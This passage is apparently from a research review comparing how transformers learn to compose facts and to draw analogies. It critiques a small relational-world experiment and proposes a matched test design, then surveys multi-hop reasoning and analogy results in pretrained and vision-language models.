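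For the held-out correspondence, $k$ is zero. A swap would need another entity that gives the same answers as the source in the same contexts. The source and its counterpart share all their labels but no answers, and two entities in the same domain rarely share even one label. The labels still determine the answer by identifying the counterpart, but no chain of swaps leads to it. A model that finds the held-out counterpart has therefore generalised in a way that the composition test never requires.

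### An answer that is never right after *f*

The missing counterpart faces a more direct obstacle during training. For any query, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_v - 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is the correct answer,}\\ p_v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit of every wrong answer in proportion to its probability. For the held-out pair, a10 and b10, each of the nine training correspondences lowers the logit of b10 after *f*.

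Early in training, the model may learn which answers follow *f* before it learns which source goes with which answer. If it spread its probability evenly over all ten entities of the second domain, its loss on these questions would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Excluding b10, the answer that the test requires, would reduce the loss to $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, so training directly but slightly favours ruling it out.

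This asymmetry could delay analogy even in a model whose two domains are already aligned. It need not last, because once the model can match sources to counterparts, b10 is already a poor match for the nine training sources, and a general penalty against it becomes nearly useless. Without weight decay, though, nothing specifically removes the penalty. Moderate weight decay would tend to shrink it, which might be one more reason why analogy emerges earlier with moderate weight decay. Minegishi and colleagues do not test this.

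The target of a held-out composed fact does not have this problem, because every entity is the right answer to 72 composed queries in its own domain, and about 65 of those are in training.

The stricter composition test, which uses facts that appear in no training chain, is closer to the analogy test, but its answers are still common in training. In Wang and colleagues' graph, an entity is the target of about 20 atomic facts, and training chains use about 19 of them, so the right answer for an unused fact is usually also right for many training chains. Accuracy on this test was still zero, so a lack of exposure to the answers can't be the only reason for failure on held-out facts.

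In Fu and colleagues' two-graph experiment, DiscoLoop composed the second graph's facts almost perfectly, even though no entity in that graph had been the right answer to a composed query in training. The comparison with analogy is imperfect, because the second graph has its own starting entities. A model that learned to penalise the second graph's entities as answers to queries about the first graph might not apply that penalty to queries with different starting entities. With *f*, the test query comes from the same domain as the nine training queries, so a penalty would carry over easily.

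An experimenter could look for the penalty in an existing model without further training. They would average each candidate's logit after *f* over the training queries for which it is wrong, then subtract this average from its logit on the test query. Suppose b4, a trained counterpart, has a logit of 3 on the test query and an average of 2, while b10 has a logit of 2 and an average of −1. The model answers b4, but the query has raised b10's logit by 3 and b4's by only 1, so the model has found the match and a general bias against b10 is hiding it. If b10 still lost after the correction, exposure would be a poor explanation.

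### What the variants can settle

Minegishi and colleagues ran several variants that address some of these objections. Larger worlds have more test questions. Two domains with 100 entities in total have 50 correspondences, with five held out, and five domains of 20 have 80, with eight held out. Analogy emerged in both cases, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky question. It also took longer to emerge as the number of entities grew, which is hard to explain as noise.

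These worlds also weaken the shortcut. Assuming the world with two domains of 50 used the default pool of 10,000 labels, about 21% of its arrows share a label with another arrow in their domain, and the shortcut is right about 89% of the time. Composition could therefore be tested more fairly in a world where analogy still emerges. However, the published result for several domains covers only analogy, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in these worlds.

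Neither variant changes answer exposure, since a held-out counterpart is still never right after the token for its domain.

The variant without *f*, in which the model completes the second of two matching triples of entities, might show whether too little exposure to the answer is the main obstacle. In this variant, an entity can be the right answer in many different triples. The paper doesn't specify whether a held-out triple ends in a pair that also occurs in training triples. If it does, the model has had plenty of exposure to the answer, but it could pass by memorising the pair. The lower accuracy in this variant would then be evidence that limited exposure isn't the main obstacle, although the longer query is also harder to process.

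The shortcut could make composition seem to emerge earlier and more reliably than it does, and missing exposure could delay analogy. Neither objection easily explains why analogy fails with 100 labels. The shortcut is much weaker there, and exposure is the same as in the default world, where analogy succeeds.

### A matched comparison

A fair comparison would vary exposure separately for each ability. For composition, the experimenter could hold out every chain that ends at one chosen entity in each domain. This removes 72 of 720 chains, the same proportion (10%) that the original experiment holds out at random, but the chosen entity is then never the correct answer to a composed query in training.

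For analogy, a third domain could provide the missing exposure. Suppose *f* links entities in the first and third domains to entities in the second, and c10 is the third-domain entity that plays the same role as a10. Training on (c10, *f*, b10) then shows the model b10 as a correct answer after *f*, while (a10, *f*, b10) stays held out. The model still has to infer from the relations that a10 and c10 correspond.

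| | Answer is right in other training queries of this type | Answer is never right in this type of query |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Hold out random chains | Hold out every chain ending at one entity |
| Analogy | Reach the same counterpart from a third domain | Hold out the counterpart's only correspondence |

The original experiment compares the upper left cell with the lower right. A matched comparison would stay within one column.

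The composition questions should also end in labels that lead to at least two different entities in the same domain, with the wrong entity as common an answer as the right one. Larger worlds provide enough of these questions. With 50 entities per domain and 10,000 labels, the held-out 10% would include over 2,000 per domain. Shrinking the pool to 100 labels would also produce them, but it prevents analogy. The network would need at least two layers to have room to chain two lookups, and a learning rate tuned for its depth. It would be sensible to hold out each chain together with its twin in the other domain, and to repeat the correspondence facts until they are as frequent as the composed ones.

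The two tests can easily be made the same size by scoring one question of each type per run and rotating the held-out facts over many runs. Each ability would then be measured by the share of runs that pass its test by a given training step, instead of by a smooth curve for one and a curve that rises in jumps for the other.

The right-hand column holds out every chain that ends at an entity, so the arrows into that entity never serve as second steps in training. Ye and colleagues' standard transformers failed on such facts. If composition failed in this column while analogy still emerged, the order of the two abilities would reverse in the same network. If analogy instead caught up with composition in the left-hand column, most of the published delay would come from exposure. Analogy would have to lag in both columns to show that finding a counterpart is harder to learn, under equal conditions,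 than chaining two facts.

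## Do pretrained language models show the same difference?

Studies of pretrained language models usually test composition or analogy, not both on the same facts, so they can't show directly whether one lags behind the other. They also use three settings, in which the model must answer immediately from facts in its weights, answer immediately from facts in its prompt, or write out its reasoning before answering. The side-by-side experiment tested its transformer in the first setting.

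In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two items ranks higher. Some questions were about familiar quantities, such as the populations of countries, and others were about people with invented heights, where the prompt compared only people next to each other in the ranking. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two familiar items but fell with the distance between two invented ones. One would expect this if a model compares familiar items using its internal vectors, where distant items are easier to tell apart, but chains together the facts in a prompt, where each extra step can introduce an error. Real populations and arbitrary heights differ in other ways too, but small transformers trained from scratch showed the same reversal on arbitrary items.

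### Two-step questions from memory

A typical two-step question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" in the same texts, or may just guess a frequent answer. They therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

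Using invented facts is a more thorough safeguard. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models did well at combining two invented facts when they could write out the steps, but failed when they had to answer directly. They could answer directly and correctly when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining.

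This resembles the failure of small transformers on unused facts. Fine-tuning on a plain statement teaches a fact in isolation, whereas pretraining may have included texts that drew conclusions from the older fact. If that is the reason, an invented fact should work better as the first step than as the second, as Ye and colleagues found in small transformers.

Tests on natural facts can't exclude every shortcut, but they show that models have improved. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reported results on a new set of questions designed so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

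| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four steps, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that end by counting from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no reasoning but give the model more positions to compute in. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two steps and 18% on three. (Its results are less certain than the others, because users can't switch off its reasoning. The test counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, which leaves a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.)

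The same models were better at adding up several facts than at chaining the same number of facts. Wang and colleagues similarly found that small transformers were better at comparing unused facts than at chaining them.

By September 2026, a newer model could handle longer chains. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* informally compares two OpenAI models on 24 questions, all answered without reasoning tokens. Four of the questions have the same answer, a chemical element. The model has to identify a capital city and the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The four questions differ only in how they describe the city.

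| Description of the capital | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts, so the difference between 62% and 70% could be due to chance. Guessing is also easier than it looks, because most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves about seven plausible elements, but it can't explain Astra's results on three to five steps.

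The post suggests that looping may be responsible. Astra is a looped transformer, so it may have several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. That would fit Kohli and colleagues' finding that looping lets small transformers compose unused facts. According to the post, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not recurrence. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the two models may differ in more than their architecture.

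Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* studies how models answer without written reasoning more systematically, using 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and 43 benchmarks. But the benchmarks include mathematics, coding and tool use, so they don't isolate the ability to chain facts.

### Chains of facts in the prompt

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between facts stored in the weights and facts given in the prompt, in *ImplicitHop*. They took chains of up to six facts from the knowledge base Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and tested large open models with reasoning switched off. For the memory test, they used a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. For the prompt test, they gave every entity an invented name and mixed the chain with 16 others that had the same relations.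 The table gives results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

| Steps | Facts in the weights | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 4 | At most 12% | 81% for Kimi |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% |

The models knew all the facts in the memory test, so their difficulty was in combining them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites similar evidence from internal analyses of language models, which often retrieved the right bridge entity but failed to use it in later layers. Having the facts both in memory and in the prompt helped most. When the prompt stated the facts using the real names, accuracy on six steps rose to between 36% and 71%.

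Perfect accuracy on two steps doesn't extend to every kind of prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave models prompts listing the links of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Nodes had three neighbours on average, so by a rough calculation, a node picked at random would be two steps away about 14% of the time. In the Wikidata chains, each step names a relation and has one answer, so a model can find the next fact by matching text, but the graph's links have no labels and most nodes have several links.

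Pretraining on ordinary text seems to develop two-step reasoning slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this ability with a very simple question about birth years. Only the largest transformers in the study, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% accuracy after training on a trillion tokens. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

Composition appears late in pretrained language models, unlike in the side-by-side experiment, perhaps because ordinary text contains few sentences that give both ends of a chain without the middle.

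### A line of symbols for Gemma

Minegishi and colleagues also looked for their analogy mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. They put two tiny domains into the prompt as a line of symbols. Written as triples, the facts are:

- (e1, a, e2) and (e1, b, e3) in one domain
- (e6, a, e4) and (e6, b, e7) in the other
- (e1, ~, e6), where the tilde does the work of *f*

The prompt ends with "e3 ~". The right answer is e7, because b leads to e3 in one domain and to e7 in the other. The numbering is irregular so that the model can't find counterparts by adding a constant.

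They used the logit lens to track the probability of the right answer through the layers. They also tracked the Dirichlet energy, which is low when the vectors of counterparts lie close together. In the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the energy began to fall in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. With more entities, the probability peaked in later layers. Llama models showed the same general pattern. In Gemma 2 9B, a trained linear probe typically detected the right answer earlier than the logit lens did, so some of the delay comes from using the logit lens.

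The pattern also appeared with ordinary language. E-KAR has 868 multiple-choice questions about which pair of words has the same relation as a given pair. In Gemma 2 9B, the energy between the given pair and the correct option fell across the layers, and then the probability of the correct option rose.

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the small transformer's mechanism is also present in language models, where it develops over layers instead of training steps. The similarity is real, but it is weak evidence for a shared mechanism because the energy compares different kinds of vectors in the two cases. In the small transformer, these are stored input embeddings, which are the same for every query, whereas Gemma computes them from the prompt while its weights stay fixed.

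The energy could also fall because of the prompt's layout, without any analogy. Counterparts are in matching positions in two parallel sentences. A comma follows both e2 and e4, a full stop follows both e3 and e7, and a relation follows both e1 and e6. Late layers prepare the prediction of the next token, so the vectors of counterparts might become more alike even in a model that couldn't answer the question. Listing the second domain's facts in reverse order would test this. For E-KAR, the energy between the given pair and the wrong options would serve as a control.

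A model could get the right answer without aligning the two domains. It could go back from e3 to the relation b, find the other place where b occurs and copy the entity that follows. This chains two lookups in the prompt, so the task may test composition as much as analogy.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of symbols. The table gives Gemma 2 2B's probabilities for one example of each wording.

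| Wording | Right answer | Most probable wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entities in angle brackets, relations a and b, tilde | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| The same, but each counterpart's number is 3 higher | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Relations and tilde replaced by r12, r23 and f, in brackets | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| No brackets and no letter "e" | 0.09 | 0.46 |

The relations are equally informative in all four cases. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that symbols such as "r" and "f" bring associations from pretraining, and that the brackets help the model keep track of entities. In both cases where the model fails, its top answer is 6, the number of e1's counterpart. The prompt has just given 6 as the answer to the previous question, so the model may be repeating it.

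### Matching objects or matching relations

Intervening on a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports such interventions on vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The model is given two sample pictures with the same made-up name and has to choose which of two other pictures the name also fits. For example, both samples might show a small object, a large one and another small one. One option repeats this pattern with new objects, while the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Young children tend to choose by object and shift towards choosing by relation as they grow up.

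| Model | Relational choices, answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |

So the larger models can already match simple relations in a prompt without writing out their reasoning, but GPT-5.4 scored only 82.5% when the pictures had to match in number.

In smaller open models, the choice can be traced through the layers. The early layers of Qwen3.5 4B and 9B represented pictures with the same objects as similar, while the later layers represented pictures with the same relation as similar. A shared relation began to affect similarity more than shared objects about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. This never happened in the 0.8B model, whose choices were at chance.

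The researchers then switched off the three attention heads that contributed most to relational choices in Gemma 4 26B. The model's relational choices fell to chance when it answered directly, but it still chose the relational match every time when it used written reasoning. Written reasoning must therefore use a different mechanism, so we can't infer how a model answers directly from its success with written reasoning. Switching off these heads also hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, more than switching off three random heads did, so they are useful beyond this task.

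### Word analogies and the parallelogram

Four-term word analogies, such as "kitten is to cat as chick is to what?", depend on knowledge stored in a model's weights. According to the parallelogram theory, the best answer lies near cat − kitten + chick, as in word embeddings. Simple similarity to the other words had predicted people's answers better than the parallelogram did, which cast doubt on the theory.

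In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the theory was wrong or people were just bad at producing analogies. They gave six language models 846 problems that people had already answered, and recruited 390 participants to rate a large sample of the answers on a seven-point scale. Answers from five of the six models got higher average ratings than people's answers, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The models' answers also fitted the parallelogram better, and answers that fitted it better tended to get higher ratings.

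The advantage came mainly from the many poor answers that only a few people gave. It disappeared when the researchers compared only the most frequent human answer with the most frequent model answer. The theory therefore seems to describe what people recognise as a good analogy better than it describes what they produce.

This is less informative about how language models find analogies. Liu and colleagues measured the parallelograms in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, so the fit doesn't show that the models compute anything similar. Two of the six models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, are reasoning models that ran with their default settings, so not all the results come from immediate answers.

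Word analogies also rarely require a missing fact. A pretrained model's training data surely includes the fact that chicks grow into chickens, whereas the small transformer's training data never included the held-out counterpart after *f*. Xu and colleagues did test fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on facts missing from the fine-tuning data, but the task was attribute transfer. Pretrained models have not had a comparable test of cross-domain analogy between facts stored in their weights.

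### Analogies with several steps

Two visual benchmarks from 2026 combine analogy with composition. Their results cover models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are not a guide to current systems, but the pattern of errors is still useful.

*CARV* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces 5,500 problems in which a model learns changes from pairs of pictures. For example, a wooden table turns red in one pair and one bottle becomes two in another, and the model has to apply both changes to a new picture. The accuracies in the table are for problems that combine all the changes from two pairs.

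| Model | One pair only | Two pairs, same starting picture | Two pairs, different starting pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.2% | 64.6% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 51.6% | 40.4% |

Three human participants solved every two-pair problem. Some of the models' drop in accuracy is expected, because two pairs give a model two chances to make a mistake. If its errors on the two pairs were independent, GPT-5.1 would score about 0.812² = 66%, close to its actual score when the pairs share a starting picture. The same estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 63%, well above its actual 51.6%. Both models scored even lower when the starting pictures differed, perhaps because the change is then harder to separate from the scene.

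In *VISANALOG*, Li, Chickering and colleagues (2026) tried to separate finding a relation from applying it. In each of their 617 questions, one to four edits, such as a rotation or a change of hue, turn picture A into picture B. The model has to work out what the same edits would do to picture C and answer a multiple-choice question about the result. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 77.4% with one edit to 30.7% with four, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

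The researchers then gave two open models the exact edits to apply. This raised InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy on two-edit questions by 38.4 percentage points, and also showing it the finished picture added only another 8.8. Finding the relation was therefore the larger problem on these questions, but with four edits the two gains were equal, at 26.7 points each. Qwen3-VL-8B gained more from being given the edits than from being shown the finished picture, whatever the number of edits. This is some evidence that the analogical part of a task can be harder than the compositional part, at least for these two models and for relations they have to find in a picture.

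### Variety in the training data

Analogy in the small relational world needed many different relation labels. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a similar need for variety in a task with abstract patterns. The model sees an example such as "dog cat cat" and must complete "sun moon" with "moon", because the pattern is ABB. If the example were "dog cat dog", the pattern would be ABA and the answer would be "sun".

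Earlier work on pretrained language models found attention heads that replace a specific token with its role, A or B. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch and tested whether these networks also relied on such roles. In the vector for the example's last token, they replaced the average representation of one role with that of the other and counted how often the answer switched to the one the opposite pattern would give.

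| Training data | Switched answers |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, two patterns | 0% |
| 100 tokens, two patterns | 5% |
| 100 tokens, ten patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens, two patterns | Close to 100% |

The networks with 100 tokens and two patterns answered new questions correctly even though the exchange rarely changed their answers. They had learned another solution, probably based on which tokens tend to fill which role. They came to rely on abstract roles only after much longer training, and accuracy alone would not have revealed this change.

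The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb found the same signs of abstract roles after removing several transformer features that seemed useful for handling symbols, and even after replacing the transformer with a plain layered network.

The comparison with pretrained models also shows that models with the same signature can work differently. Both kinds of transformer have heads that detect roles. To apply the pattern, pretrained models use two further kinds of attention head, while the transformers trained from scratch gradually rotate the vectors until the right token is in the position from which the model reads its answer. A similar check on Gemma 2 would exchange the vectors of two entities' roles and test whether the model names the other counterpart.
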